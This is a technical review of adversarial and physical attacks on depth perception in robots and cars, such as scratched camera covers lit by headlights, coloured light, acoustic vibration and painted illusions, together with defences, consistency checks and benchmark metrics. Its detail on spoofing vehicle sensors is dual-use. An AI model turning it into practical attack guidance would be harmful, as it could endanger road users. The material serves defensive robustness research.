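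Nolte, Hennes and colleagues (2017), in *A Note on the Depth-from-Defocus Mechanism of Jumping Spiders*, modelled the eye of another species and applied a standard two-picture defocus algorithm. The algorithm's median distance error was 7.21% when they averaged the pictures across the thickness of each layer. They used only green light to exclude the effect of colour, so their result does not show how the algorithm would respond to red light.

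A robot's error would depend on its lens. A simple glass lens has a focal length about 1% longer in red light than in green, a difference of about 1.25 dioptres for an 8 mm lens. A camera with this lens, calibrated in green light, would measure a surface at 2 m as 0.57 m away in red light. Most camera lenses combine several pieces of glass to reduce this effect, so their error should be much smaller.

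Some compact depth sensors have simpler optics. In *Compact single-shot metalens depth sensors inspired by eyes of jumping spiders*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2019) built one with metalenses, which use very small surface structures to control light. Metalenses often focus different colours at very different distances, so light of a colour other than the one used for calibration can cause depth errors. A filter that admits only the calibration colour would prevent most of this error but also darken the picture.

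Coloured light should bias distance estimates from a focus sweep or a defocus pair in the same direction as it biased the spider's. A coded aperture would also give the wrong distance, because colour changes the size of the blur kernel. The attacker's lamp would have to outshine the normal light on the surface. Strongly coloured paint could cause a similar error without an attacker.

### A scratch and a bright light

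The scratched covers that He and colleagues studied have little effect until bright light reaches them. The scratch then scatters some of it into a streak that can cross the image of a nearby vehicle and change its estimated distance. A car's own headlights can trigger the attack at night, as can sunlight reflected from its body during the day.

He and colleagues simulated streaks in 892 frames from nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes. They kept the scratches the same throughout each sequence of frames, because a real attacker couldn't adjust them later. The table gives the average change in estimated distance as a percentage of the true distance.

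| Network | Light | Random scratches | Nearer attack | Farther attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | Day | −3.0% | −20.3% | +14.3% |
| Monodepth2 | Night | −7.8% | −29.1% | +8.5% |
| md4all | Day | −1.1% | −15.7% | +11.5% |
| md4all | Night | −3.3% | −32.4% | +23.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | Day | −0.6% | −9.3% | +5.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | Night | +6.2% | −8.8% | +35.9% |

Random scratches had smaller effects than optimised ones, so ordinary wear is less dangerous than a deliberate attack, though not harmless. Optimised scratches kept between 24% and 92% of their effect when tested on new scenes and vehicles seen from similar positions. Networks that detect whole vehicles and estimate their positions were less sensitive, with average shifts of at most 8.5%.

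For the physical test, the researchers put a clean transparent cover over one camera and a scratched one over another, then drove a car towards both cameras. They had no lidar, so they used the distance estimate from the camera with the clean cover as the reference. The attack worked best when the car was 15 to 30 m away. In the strongest case, the estimated distance was about 20 m with the clean cover and about 26 m with the scratched one.

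Two controls support the conclusion that the streak caused the shift. When both covers were clean, the two cameras' estimates differed by at most about 1.5% during the day. At night they differed by 3.3% for md4all and 5.7% for a vehicle detector, probably because the headlights entered the two cameras at slightly different angles. With the scratched cover on but the car's lights off, the average shift was only 0.1% for md4all and 1.6% for the detector.

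In the stereo test, the researchers recorded a scene with an Intel RealSense camera, first with clean covers over both of its cameras and then with a scratched glass cover over one. The depth map then showed a continuous surface about 2 m away where the real surface was 21 m away. The streak from the scratch appeared in only one view, so the software must have matched it to something unrelated in the other. The test shows that a second camera doesn't guarantee protection, but it covers only one scene and doesn't measure how often the error would occur.

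He and colleagues tested three kinds of defence with md4all:

- **Flare removal.** Two programs reduced the farther shift at night from 23.0% to 21.5% and 19.6%. They worked better in daylight, when 30% to 45% of the shift remained. One also removed real headlights from the picture, and the slower program increased processing time from about 15 to 170 milliseconds per frame.
- **Image enhancement.** Four programs that brightened the picture, reduced noise or increased contrast left a farther shift of 15.9% to 22.6% at night. The contrast program made the nearer attack worse, increasing its shift from 32.4% to 37.8%.
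- **Adversarial training.** The researchers trained the network on scratched pictures, then designed new scratches against it. These still caused nighttime shifts of 33.5% nearer and 20.2% farther. The network's error without an attack also rose at night, from 13.9% to 19.8%.

The scratch has to suit the viewing angle and distance, and it needs a bright light in the right place. Streaks from too many other lights can hide the intended one. He et al. did not test systems that combine the camera with lidar or radar, or cameras behind a windscreen, where the curved glass and greater distance from the lens could change the result.

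### What stray light would do to a focus measurement

None of these flare or scratch experiments included a focus-based sensor. However, He and colleagues calculated that refocusing their camera from 3 m to infinity would change the streak's length by only 0.2%. The scratch is so close to the lens that it stays far out of focus at every normal setting.

A focus sweep should therefore resist the streak fairly well. If the streak looks nearly the same in every picture, it adds no sharpness peak at a false distance. It can still hide detail on the real surface, leaving a gap or a noisy estimate in the depth map. This deduction is less certain close to the lamp, because the calculation covers the streak's length but not how its width or brightness changes with focus.

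A streak that looks the same in both pictures of a defocus pair could produce a false distance. A real surface is equally blurred in both pictures only if it lies at one particular distance between the two focus settings, so the streak would look like a surface at that distance. In the earlier example, with one picture focused at infinity and the other at 2 m, that distance is 4 m. In the Focal Split formula, the difference between the pictures would be close to zero, and the estimate would approach a/b whatever the true distance. A confidence check that accepts any area with strong contrast might not remove the error.

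Rolling-shutter stripes would cause a similar problem, because their sharpness depends on the flicker and the exposure time, not on where the lens is focused. Identical stripes in both pictures of a defocus pair would pull the depth estimate towards the same fixed distance. If the stripes fell on different rows, they would create a difference between the pictures unrelated to depth.

Lens flare poses a particular risk for a coded aperture. Bright light reflecting inside a lens can create ghosts, which often take the outline of the aperture and so can look like polygons in ordinary cameras. With a patterned mask in the lens, a ghost could take the shape of the mask. Software that judges distance from the size of that shape might then report a surface that isn't there. The lens would largely determine the ghost's size, so an attacker could move the false surface around the picture more easily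 than choose its distance.

The mismatch that DoubleStar exploits should not occur in a focus sweep, because a sweep doesn't pair points from separate cameras. The sweep should find the lamp's actual distance unless the lamp is too bright for the sensor, in which case the middle of the glare will be uniformly white, with no detail to focus on. The outcome for dual-pixel sensors is less certain, because a scratch near one side of the lens could affect one half-image more than the other, as the scratched cover did with the stereo camera.

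### Sound and vibration

Sound can blur a picture by interfering with the camera's image stabiliser, which moves part of the camera to compensate for shaking. *Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors* describes sound that makes the stabiliser's motion sensor register false movement, which the stabiliser then compensates for. In Northeastern University's *There are ghosts in your machine*, Kevin Fu, who worked on the attack, compares the effect to an opera singer shattering a wine glass.

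Pulsed lasers can also produce the sound. *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper on this method, applied blur measured from drone pictures to two image datasets, and the average precision of the YOLOv8 object detector fell by 41.1%.

Sound can also disrupt cameras without a stabiliser. Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026), in *Giving AI a Headache*, fixed a webcam to a loudspeaker and pointed it at pictures on a monitor. Sound at 20 to 30 Hz and 155 to 180 Hz reduced the rate of object detection by nearly 10%. The researchers suspect that the cause is the webcam's autofocus lens, which is light and can move towards or away from the sensor, but they did not confirm this. Attaching the camera to the loudspeaker also made the vibration stronger than it would be from across a room.

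None of these studies measured depth, but moving an autofocus lens would especially disrupt depth measurements based on focus. The example camera's focus settings for infinity and 5 m are only 13 µm apart, so an unexpected lens movement of 5 µm would make a surface at 5 m focus as if it were at 3.6 or 8.2 m, depending on the direction.

The effect also depends on how fast the lens vibrates relative to the exposure time. During a 30-millisecond exposure, a lens vibrating at 170 Hz completes about five cycles, so the picture averages the lens's positions and the focus peak becomes lower and broader. At 25 Hz, a 10-millisecond exposure covers only a quarter of a cycle. Each picture in a sweep could then have a different focus error, and the sharpest one might correspond to the wrong distance.

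Taking both pictures of a defocus pair at once would not remove this error, because the moving lens would change the focus of both. It should protect better against the sideways blur that a stabiliser causes, because both pictures would contain the same motion blur, which cancels in the Focal Split calculation much as printed blur does. If the camera took the pictures one after the other, sound could blur only one of them, and the software would calculate a false depth from the difference. With a coded aperture, sideways movement would smear the mask's shape and make its size harder to measure.

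Stereo would also measure depth wrongly if a stabiliser moved one of its lenses sideways. In the example camera, a movement of 3 µm would shift the disparity by about one pixel, which is a depth error of 0.3 m at 10 m. In their first lens study, Zhou and colleagues note that cameras on vehicles and drones usually have fixed focus because it withstands vibration best. A fixed-focus lens can't sweep its focus, but it can still provide a defocus pair with a beam splitter, as in Focal Split.

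## Checking one depth cue against another

Most attacks affect some depth cues more than others. A poster of a distant road can fool a monocular network, but its blur and stereo disparity still match the distance to the paper. A repeating pattern can fool stereo matching without changing the focus setting at which the surface looks sharpest. A robot that estimates depth in two ways can therefore treat a disagreement as a warning, provided that both cues are precise enough at that distance and the attack hasn't shifted both estimates together.

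### When a gap between two cues means something

The robot first has to estimate depth separately from each cue, so that an error in one doesn't carry over into the other. It also needs an uncertainty for each estimate, because a 5 m difference between them matters at close range but may be within normal error at 50 m.

Inverse distance, 1/u, makes the comparison easier, because equal changes in it produce equal changes in blur or disparity. It follows from the sensitivity formula that a measurement error of e pixels produces the same uncertainty in inverse distance however far away the surface is:

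σ = e·p/(D·v)

If two cues give inverse distances q₁ and q₂, with uncertainties σ₁ and σ₂, the robot can divide the gap by the combined uncertainty:

|q₁ − q₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

A score above 3 is a reasonable sign that the two cues disagree. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, chance alone produces such a score in about 0.3% of comparisons.

Suppose a flat picture shows an open road, and a monocular network estimates that part of the road is 50 m away, with its usual error of 20%. The example lens measures blur to within half a pixel using two focus settings, and the example stereo pair measures disparity to within 0.3 pixels.

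| Actual distance of picture | Score, lens against network | Score, stereo against network | Distances the lens allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 13 | 117 | 1.6–2.6 m |
| 20 m | 0.8 | 7.3 | Anything beyond 6.2 m |

At 2 m, stereo and the lens measurement are both precise enough to correct the network's estimate, but at 20 m only stereo is. The lens measurement there is consistent with both 20 m and 50 m, so the robot has to treat it as inconclusive and not as support for the network. It does still rule out a surface nearer than about 6 m.

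On these assumptions, the lens can contradict the 50 m estimate only when the picture is within 7.5 m. A delivery robot travelling at 1.5 m/s would then have five seconds to react, and a car at 50 km/h would have about half a second.

When two depth cues disagree, the robot can slow down and measure again with a different focus setting or from a new position. If the estimates still disagree and the nearer one is within the robot's stopping distance, the robot should stop.

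The network's 20% error is the least reliable number in this example. An attack can make a network's output badly wrong without lowering its confidence, so the uncertainty should come from tests on ordinary scenes rather than from the network's confidence in the current image.

### Stereo combined with dual pixels

*Du²Net* (2020) combines stereo and dual-pixel depth on Google's Pixel 4 phone. The phone's two cameras form the stereo pair, and the main camera's dual-pixel sensor adds two views less than about 1 mm apart. The dual-pixel baseline is at right angles to the stereo baseline, so lines that give no disparity along one give some along the other.

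The network calculates a confidence for every candidate disparity, separately for each cue, and combines the confidences. Before the final refinement, combining them reduced the average disparity error from 1.023 pixels with stereo alone to 0.889. Combining two finished disparity maps reduced it only to 0.969, which supports keeping each cue's uncertainty until the cues are compared. After refinement, the error was 0.802 pixels, compared with 0.935 for a similar network that used only stereo. The improvement was larger on surfaces that one camera couldn't see, where the error fell from 3.12 to 2.40 pixels.

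Du²Net was designed to produce cleaner edges for photographic effects, not to protect against spoofing. Its dual pixels might help against a repeating pattern, since the amount of blur could show which of several stereo matches is right. But Du²Net outputs a single depth map and doesn't warn when the two cues disagree.

The network also adjusts the dual-pixel disparities to fit the stereo ones. It finds the scale and offset that match them best, because phones often don't record their focus distance and aperture accurately. If an attack shifted the stereo depth over most of the picture, this step would shift the dual-pixel depth as well and hide much of the disagreement. Using a camera whose scale and offset are already known avoids the problem. Kang and colleagues worked out these constants for their camera from surfaces at known distances.

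*Adaptive Fusion of Single-View and Multi-View Depth for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) combines a monocular depth estimate with a multi-view estimate from several camera positions. Earlier methods failed when the recorded positions contained errors, so this system selects the more reliable estimate for each region. An attacker could exploit this by making the multi-view estimate look unreliable, which could push the system towards the monocular estimate, which the attacker can control with a poster.

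### Stereo networks that borrow monocular knowledge

Stereo cameras have little detail to match on a blank wall, and on glass or a mirror they may match a reflection instead of the surface. A monocular network can often estimate the depth of such surfaces from their surroundings, so many recent stereo networks use one. According to *PromptStereo* (2026), which is itself one of these designs, some use a monocular model's internal features and others use its depth estimates as guidance. Either approach could leave the stereo network vulnerable to the painted scenes that fool monocular models.

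*FoundationStereo* (Wen, Trepte and colleagues, 2025) uses features from Depth Anything V2 but not its depth map. The features affect which points look alike, but the distance still comes from disparity. On Middlebury, a standard set of indoor stereo pictures, the disparity was off by more than 2 pixels at 1.1% of pixels, compared with 7.5% for an earlier network. Neither network had trained on Middlebury. The borrowed features explain only part of this gain, because the error roughly doubled when the team trained without its own million synthetic stereo pairs.

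The team also replaced training scenes that an early version of the network got mostly wrong, sometimes because of severe repetition. Replacing them makes sense for ordinary accuracy, but it leaves the network fewer training examples of the repetitive patterns that stereo attackers use.

Bartolomei, Tosi and colleagues (2024), in *Stereo Anywhere*, tested whether illusions would cause errors in a network that combines stereo and single-image depth cues. Their network computes one set of matching scores from the two pictures and another from depth maps estimated from each picture alone. During training, they randomly corrupted parts of one set so that the network had to learn when to rely on the other. Their test set, MonoTrap, has 26 scenes with flat patterns that depict features such as holes in walls and floors.

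Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a larger collection for *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*. Its real-world test set has 617 frames of paintings, printed pictures and screens. Their network uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to estimate where stereo is likely to fail.

| Method | Average distance error, MonoTrap | Pixels off by more than 2, Yao and colleagues' collection |
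|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 (one picture) | 53.5% | 61% |
| DUSt3R (several pictures) | – | 53% |
| VGGT (several pictures) | – | 53% |
| RAFT-Stereo | 5.0% | 24% |
| Stereo Anywhere | 3.5% | – |
| Yao and colleagues' combined network | – | 27% |

Part of the monocular model's 53.5% error came from fitting its relative depth to true distances, because the illusions distorted the fit. A more robust fit reduced the error to 27.9%, still over five times that of stereo.

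RAFT-Stereo's 24% may also be too high. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (Karim, Samin and colleagues, 2026) later found that, for one category in the collection, the reference depth inside the screen differed from the stereo pictures by about 3 pixels.

Yao and colleagues attribute the errors of DUSt3R and VGGT, two large networks that combine several views, to a strong monocular bias. That is plausible, but both networks were also less precise without illusions. On the non-transparent surfaces of another data set, Booster, DUSt3R got 47% of pixels wrong and VGGT 32%, compared with 13% for RAFT-Stereo.

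Monocular knowledge clearly helped on glass and mirrors. On the Booster benchmark, which includes many such surfaces, Stereo Anywhere got 9.0% of pixels wrong, compared with 17.8% for RAFT-Stereo. So far, monocular knowledge seems to improve stereo on difficult materials without causing it to mistake a painted hole for a real one, as long as the network still relies enough on explicit matching.

To handle mirrors, Stereo Anywhere discards a stereo match if the monocular depth estimates from both views agree on a nearer surface. A painting of an object that seems to stick out of a wall might trigger this rule and create a false obstacle.

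The other is a repeating pattern inside a painted scene, where the painted perspective could bias the monocular part toward a false match. None of these papers specifically tests that combination.

Monocular estimates can also get worse as a robot approaches. *The 3D Mirage* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2025) collects 468 photographs of street art, murals and advertisements that appear three-dimensional. In one example, Depth Anything V2 correctly estimated a painted road as flat from the full picture, but produced false obstacles when the researchers cropped the picture to the painting. As a robot drives towards the painting, the surroundings similarly leave its view, while blur and disparity become more informative.

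### Moving the camera

A single camera can create a baseline by moving. A 200 mm step sideways gives a wider baseline than the stereo pair's 120 mm, but the robot can use it to measure distance only if the scene stays still and the robot knows how far it moved. A 10% error in the step length causes a 10% error in the estimated distance.

Driving forward works too, but less well for objects straight ahead, because a detail at the centre of the picture doesn't move, whatever its distance. After 20 cm, a wall that was 2 m away looks 11% larger, while a real scene 50 m away looks only 0.4% larger. A detail 200 pixels from the centre would therefore move by 22 pixels on the wall and by less than 1 pixel in the real scene.

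Karim and colleagues move the camera to choose between explanations of an image. What looks like a corridor could be a real corridor, a flat panel showing one, a mirror or a view through a window. For each possible camera movement, their program predicts how the image would change under each explanation. It then chooses the movement with the largest difference between its two most similar predictions, and abstains if no available movement can separate the remaining explanations.

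In simulated scenes without windows, the program answered 61.0% of the time and was always right. A version that instead maximised the total difference between predictions answered 43.1% of the time. With abstention switched off, that version gave confident answers on 76.4% of the scenes that no movement could resolve.

The researchers then used real photographs of posters, printed sheets and monitors from Yao and colleagues' collection, with initial depth estimates from twelve monocular networks. One camera movement, typically about 20 cm with a turn of 22 degrees, reduced the median distance error from 4.35% to 2.98%, but made the estimate worse in 9.3% of cases.

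When the surface's position differed noticeably between the two explanations, the program recognised the flat panel 64.4% of the time. Every surface in this test was a panel, so the result doesn't show how often the program would mistake a real corridor for a picture.

With a fixed 63 mm stereo baseline instead of a chosen movement, the program abstained in 69.8% of cases. RAFT-Stereo's results show that stereo can measure these surfaces, but the program was checking whether two predicted pictures differed enough in brightness rather than measuring distance afresh. The pictures may not differ enough on a plain surface or where the monocular error is small.

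Windows are a more basic problem because a scene behind a thin pane moves in almost the same way as one with no pane. When windows were added to the possible explanations, the program abstained on every ordinary scene as well as every window. Faint reflections in the glass helped, but even then only 48.1% of the ordinary scenes could be identified by any movement.

Moving the camera to a new view can also weaken an adversarial patch, because even a patch optimised for many views may fail from some of them. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) pairs a network that interprets the scene over several views with another that chooses the next camera movement. Yang, Wu and colleagues found in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) that this design often returned to views it had already tried, because it planned only one step ahead. Their version plans several steps ahead. It reduced the attack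 success rate by 95%, and they report that it also withstood adaptive attacks. They tested it on object classification, face recognition and object detection, so the 95% figure doesn't apply to depth perception.

### Lidar and other active sensors

Lidar and time-of-flight cameras don't depend on blur or on matching two pictures. Bartolomei, Yao and their colleagues used a lidar camera as the reference for their printed scenes. Zhou and colleagues expect lidar, radar or ultrasound to defeat their added-lens attack, but warn that a system could still lose accuracy if it mixes in the monocular estimate. For example, a robot that averages a true distance of 10 m with a false one of 20 m gets 15 m. Comparing the two distances instead would at least reveal the conflict.

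Attackers can also spoof active sensors, for example with the false laser pulses mentioned earlier. The face login in *Spoofing 3D Face Authentication with A Single Photo* used a structured-light camera, which projects an infrared pattern and calculates depth from how the pattern falls on a surface. The attackers projected infrared light onto a photograph so that the pattern resembled the one a real face would produce. A monocular network would probably not have exposed this attack, because the photograph and the false infrared pattern showed the same face.

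### Attacks on the comparison

When depth cues disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The table gives the readings expected from the geometry for three attacks described earlier, including one in which the most common reading is wrong.

| Attack | Monocular network | Blur or focus | Stereo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster of a distant road, 2 m away | About 50 m | 2 m | 2 m |
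| Pattern repeating every 60 mm, 3 m away | Depends on the surroundings | 3 m | Possibly 6 m |
| Weak convex lens over both cameras, wall 2 m away | About 2 m | 10 m | 10 m |

In the last case, a robot that followed the majority, or always trusted optics over a network, would choose 10 m.

Cues that share a lens are especially likely to fail together. An added lens or strongly coloured light shifts depth from focus, depth from defocus and coded-aperture depth in the same direction, so comparing them gives little protection. In the Du²Net phone, the dual-pixel camera is also one of the two stereo cameras, so damage to its lens could affect both dual-pixel and stereo depth. He and colleagues found that one scratched cover was enough to corrupt stereo depth.

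False alarms limit how sensitive the test can be. A robot that compares 100 patches of the picture 30 times a second would get about eight scores above 3 every second by chance. Raising the threshold to 5 would reduce this to about one every ten minutes, but the example lens could then contradict the 50 m estimate only within 4.8 m, down from 7.5 m. Real errors cluster around edges and shiny surfaces, so false alarms would probably be more frequent than these figures.

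Ordinary posters, televisions and mirrors would make depth cues disagree even with no attacker present, and correcting these disagreements automatically can make the depth worse. Karim and colleagues took every region that an object detector flagged and replaced its depth with a flat surface fitted to its surroundings, which made the depth worse in 52.7% of cases. That fell to 0.8% when they made the change only after their test had ruled out the network's estimate.

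An adaptive attacker could try to keep the gap below the threshold. With the example lens and a threshold of 3, an attack could make the network estimate that a surface 4 m away is about 8.5 m away without causing an alarm. The robot could instead plan for the nearest distance the lens measurement allows, about 2.8 m, but it would have to drive more slowly.

The attacker could also remove cues from the comparison, for example with a poster so blurred that it leaves gaps in the focus and stereo depth maps. The attack succeeds if the robot accepts the monocular network's estimate whenever no other cue contradicts it. Treating the gaps as possible obstacles prevents this, but the robot would then also hesitate in front of plain white walls.

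## Measuring depth error under attack

Studies of attacks on depth perception report results in metres, percentages, pixels of disparity, or the share of an object that seemed to vanish. Most of these measures come from ordinary accuracy tests, which average over a whole image, but an attacker usually cares about one object in it.

### Two depth maps with the same score

Suppose a depth map from the example stereo camera has 4 rows of 10 pixels. A post 5 m away fills two pixels, and a wall 20 m away fills the other 38. The post has a disparity of 64 pixels and the wall 16.

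In one faulty version of this map, every distance is 15% too long, which puts the post at 5.75 m and the wall at 23 m. In a second, the wall is correct, but the post's two pixels are also set to 20 m, so the post disappears.

Four common measures compare the true distance Z with the estimate Ẑ, or the true disparity d with the estimate d̂:

- Absolute error is |Ẑ − Z|, in metres.
- Relative error is |Ẑ − Z|/Z. Papers usually call its average AbsRel.
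- End-point error is |d̂ − d|, in pixels.
- D1 is the share of bad pixels, meaning those with an end-point error above both 3 pixels and 5% of d.

| Measure | Whole map, all 15% too far | Whole map, post vanished | Post only, all 15% too far | Post only, post vanished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 2.9 m | 0.75 m | 0.75 m | 15 m |
| Mean relative error | 15% | 15% | 15% | 300% |
| Mean end-point error | 2.4 pixels | 2.4 pixels | 8.3 pixels | 48 pixels |
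| D1 | 5% | 5% | 100% | 100% |

When computed over the whole map, three of the measures are identical for both maps, and absolute error is lower for the map missing the post, even though a robot using that map would drive into the post and one using the other map could steer safely. Measuring error only inside the attacked region reveals the difference, except with D1, which counts 8-pixel and 48-pixel errors equally.

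Xing and colleagues changed D1 for this reason when they tested their disappearing patch. They counted a pixel only if its estimated disparity was also less than 1/k of the true value, which means it appeared at more than k times its true distance. With k set to 2, the vanished post scores 100% and the post that is 15% too far scores zero. They treated a patch as having disappeared if it scored above about 80%.

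A rule like this is needed to calculate an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve a stated goal. A large error doesn't always mean the attack succeeded. One of Xing and colleagues' simpler patches caused an average end-point error of 48 pixels in PSMNet, but only 3.4% of its pixels met the rule for vanishing.

Error thresholds need units, and measures that count changed pixels need a minimum change in depth. Zhao and colleagues set the threshold for their hiding error at 20 without saying whether this means metres or pixels. Their coverage measure counts any change in a pixel's estimated depth, however small.

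### Direction and scale

It also matters to a robot whether an object seems too near or too far. He et al. use a signed relative error, (Ẑ − Z)/Z, where Ẑ is the estimated depth and Z is the true depth, so the error is positive when the object seems too far away. To isolate the shift caused by the attack, they subtract the error without the attack from the error with it.

The shift in estimated distance measures the attacker's influence, but not the final error. At night, Monodepth2 underestimated distances by an average of 11.2% even without an attack. Scratches designed to make cars seem farther away added 8.5 percentage points, which brought the average closer to the true distance. Scratches designed to make cars seem nearer subtracted 29.1 points, for a total error of about −40%. With that error, a car 20 m away would appear to be about 12 m away, while the shift alone would put it at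 about 14 m.

Signed errors can also cancel out in an average, so a study should report their spread as well. It should count missed objects separately. In He and colleagues' daytime tests, scratches made vehicle detectors miss 6% to 8% of the vehicles they had found in clean pictures. The average shift excluded these vehicles because they no longer had an estimated distance.

Testers have to convert the output of relative-depth networks to metres, which creates another difficulty. If the tester chose the scale that best fitted the post after the attack, the false 20 m would become 5 m and the error would disappear. He and colleagues avoided this by calculating the scale from the clean estimate and applying it to both pictures.

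### From edited pictures to a real sensor

Most attack studies begin with digital insertion, in which software adds the attack to existing images. This allows tests on hundreds of scenes, but a stereo attack needs correct geometry in both views. Xing and colleagues gave their patch a size in metres and a position in space. They used the dataset's camera calibration to calculate where the patch's corners would appear in each image, and warped the patch to fit.

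Curved objects and optical effects require a more complete physical model. Zhao and colleagues rendered their camouflaged car separately for each camera, varied the lighting and favoured colours that a printer could reproduce. For an attack using engraved scratches, He and colleagues calculated each streak from the scratch, the camera and the position of the light. They also simulated careless engraving and found that an angle error of 5 degrees left at least 76% of the effect.

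For depth from defocus, realistic rendering is harder than blurring an ordinary picture. Zuo, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Zero-Shot Depth from Defocus* that real blur depends on the three-dimensional scene, so a filter applied to a flat picture only approximates it. They therefore made one of their test sets by tracing rays of light through 200 computer-generated scenes.

The next stage uses a real print, lamp or damaged lens cover. Xing and colleagues' patch caused smaller errors when printed than in digital tests. Several studies used scale models at this stage, but these would not be suitable for a focus-based sensor, because blur depends on the object's actual distance.

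A test on a commercial sensor also covers the maker's calibration, matching software and filters. Of these stages, it is the closest to conditions on a real robot, but the tester often can't see which step failed. Testers should measure the true distance with lidar or a tape measure, since an earlier estimate from the same sensor may already be wrong.

### Controls

Estimated depth would change somewhat even without a successful attack. Comparing the attack pattern with a random pattern of the same size shows how much of the effect comes from the design. In Zhao and colleagues' simulations, random texture changed the estimated depth of 2% to 5% of the vehicle's pixels, while the optimised camouflage changed 55% to 60%.

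Repeated clean recordings, made without an attack, show how much the depth estimate varies on its own. He et al. fitted a short-term trend to each clean recording and measured the scatter around it. They treated shifts within that scatter as probably ordinary variation.

A third control leaves the attack in place but removes its trigger, as He and colleagues did by switching off the car's lights.

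The headlight tests show why a clean camera should record the same conditions as the scratched one. With the headlights pointing straight at the cameras, a detector lost the car in every frame from the scratched camera and in 6.1% of frames from the clean one. With high beams, it lost the car in every frame from both cameras, so those losses could not be attributed to the scratch.

### New scenes, other networks and adaptive attackers

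An attack optimised on one set of pictures may exploit details found only in those pictures. To check for this, researchers need to test the attack on entire scenes that were not used to optimise it, as He and colleagues did, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical.

Testing scratches on a network they weren't designed for shows what an attacker could achieve without access to the victim's software. Scratches designed for DCPI-Depth shifted md4all's estimates by 23.7% at night, compared with 31.8% for scratches designed for md4all. He and colleagues designed scratches to shift depth in each direction, but reported only the larger shift. The result therefore shows that a scratch can disrupt an unfamiliar network, but not that the attacker can choose the direction of the shift.

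Transfer can also change the kind of failure. The same study applied scratches designed to fool depth networks to vehicle detectors. The detectors lost 13% to 52% of the vehicles, but the average distance of the vehicles they still detected hardly changed.

A fair test of a defence gives an adaptive attacker at least as large a budget as the original attacker had, because the budget affects the measured error. For Monodepth2 at night, increasing the number of trial designs from 20 to 200 raised the nearer shift from 23.9% to 33.4%. With 100 trials, using four scratches instead of one raised it from 23.0% to 40.3%, but also made the streaks more visible. A defence tested with 20 trials could therefore look stronger than it is. Testers can increase the budget until the result stops changing, then report both the budget and the result.

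### Benchmarks for natural corruption

Corruption benchmarks measure how much fog, noise, motion blur and similar problems degrade depth estimates. These corruptions don't target a particular network, so the results describe typical conditions rather than the worst case. Errors can be much larger in the worst case, as they were for optimised scratches compared with random ones.

In *RoboDepth*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested 42 monocular networks on 18 simulated corruptions. Six involve weather and lighting, six involve sensor faults and movement, and six involve noise and data processing. The outdoor set, KITTI-C, applies each corruption at five strengths.

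Their basic score combines AbsRel with δ1, the share of pixels whose estimated distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true one:

DEE = (AbsRel − δ1 + 1)/2

For each type of corruption, RoboDepth adds up a network's depth estimation error (DEE) across five levels of severity and divides the total by Monodepth2's. The mean corruption error is the average of these ratios. Monodepth2 therefore scores 100%, and lower scores are better. The best of the 32 outdoor networks, a high-resolution version of MonoViT, scored 75%.

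A second score, the mean resilience rate, is the share of a network's clean accuracy that remains under corruption, where accuracy is 1 − DEE. A poor network can do well on this score because it has less accuracy to lose. Monodepth2 without pre-training kept 92% of its accuracy under sensor faults and movement, compared with 90% for the standard version, but its depth maps under corruption were slightly worse.

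Neither score is suitable for detecting a missing obstacle. The map without the post would cause a collision, yet its DEE is only 0.10, which is better than the best network's average of 0.187 on the corrupted pictures.

*The RoboDepth Challenge* (2023) turned the benchmark into a competition with outdoor and indoor tracks. Entrants were not allowed to train on any of the 18 corruptions, because the aim was to test networks on unfamiliar conditions.

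*OpenDepth* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent results. Its network starts from an image-editing model and learns to produce similar internal features for clean and degraded versions of a picture. The table gives AbsRel as a percentage for four KITTI-C corruptions, and for ordinary KITTI pictures and real night scenes from nuScenes.

| Network | Ordinary | Dark | Snow | Motion blur | Noise | Real night |
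|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDepth | 6.3 | 12.6 | 11.7 | 11.8 | 14.1 | 14.5 |
| DepthAnything-AC | 8.3 | 13.0 | 11.4 | 12.6 | 15.3 | 19.8 |
| Depth Anything V2 | 8.3 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 15.7 | 20.0 |
| Depth Pro | 6.8 | 14.5 | 19.7 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 21.8 |

Good accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't guarantee robustness. Depth Pro does better than Depth Anything V2 on these pictures but much worse in simulated snow. Zhang and colleagues trained OpenDepth on degraded pictures that included darkness, snow and blur, so these corruptions were not entirely new to it. They also fitted each depth map to the true distances before scoring it, so the scores don't reflect errors in overall scale.

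In *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025) altered the objects, materials, lighting and camera settings in computer-generated scenes instead of degrading the picture. They produced 13,693 versions and measured how much the error of nine networks varied. Changing the focal length while moving the camera to keep an object the same size in the image caused about three times as much variation in error as changing the lighting.

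They score the object of interest separately, which is useful for studying attacks. But they also fit the scale using only that object's pixels, so an object that kept its shape but appeared twice as far away could still score well.

*DispBench* (2025) tests stereo disparity estimation under synthetic corruptions. *RobustSpring* (2025) covers stereo and two kinds of motion estimation, with corruptions adapted to depth, time and the two camera views. For example, fog should hide distant surfaces more than near ones in both images.

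### Benchmarks for focus

RoboDepth includes defocus blur, but only as a fault that makes monocular estimation harder. Depth from defocus has its own benchmark, ZEDD, which Zuo and colleagues built from 100 real indoor and outdoor scenes. They photographed each scene at nine focus distances from 0.82 to 8.1 m and measured the true depth with lidar.

The FOSSA network compares the same patch across five pictures and receives the focus distance of each. Its average relative error was 8.9%, compared with 20.1% for Depth Pro, which received one sharp picture. Earlier focus and defocus networks had errors of at least 35%.

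FOSSA starts from the weights of Depth Anything V2, so it could still rely on a scene's appearance. It clearly uses focus too, because the error of a smaller version rose from 9.9% to 39.9% when the researchers replaced the focus distances with the order of the pictures. Neither fact shows which cue would determine its depth estimate in front of a painted corridor.

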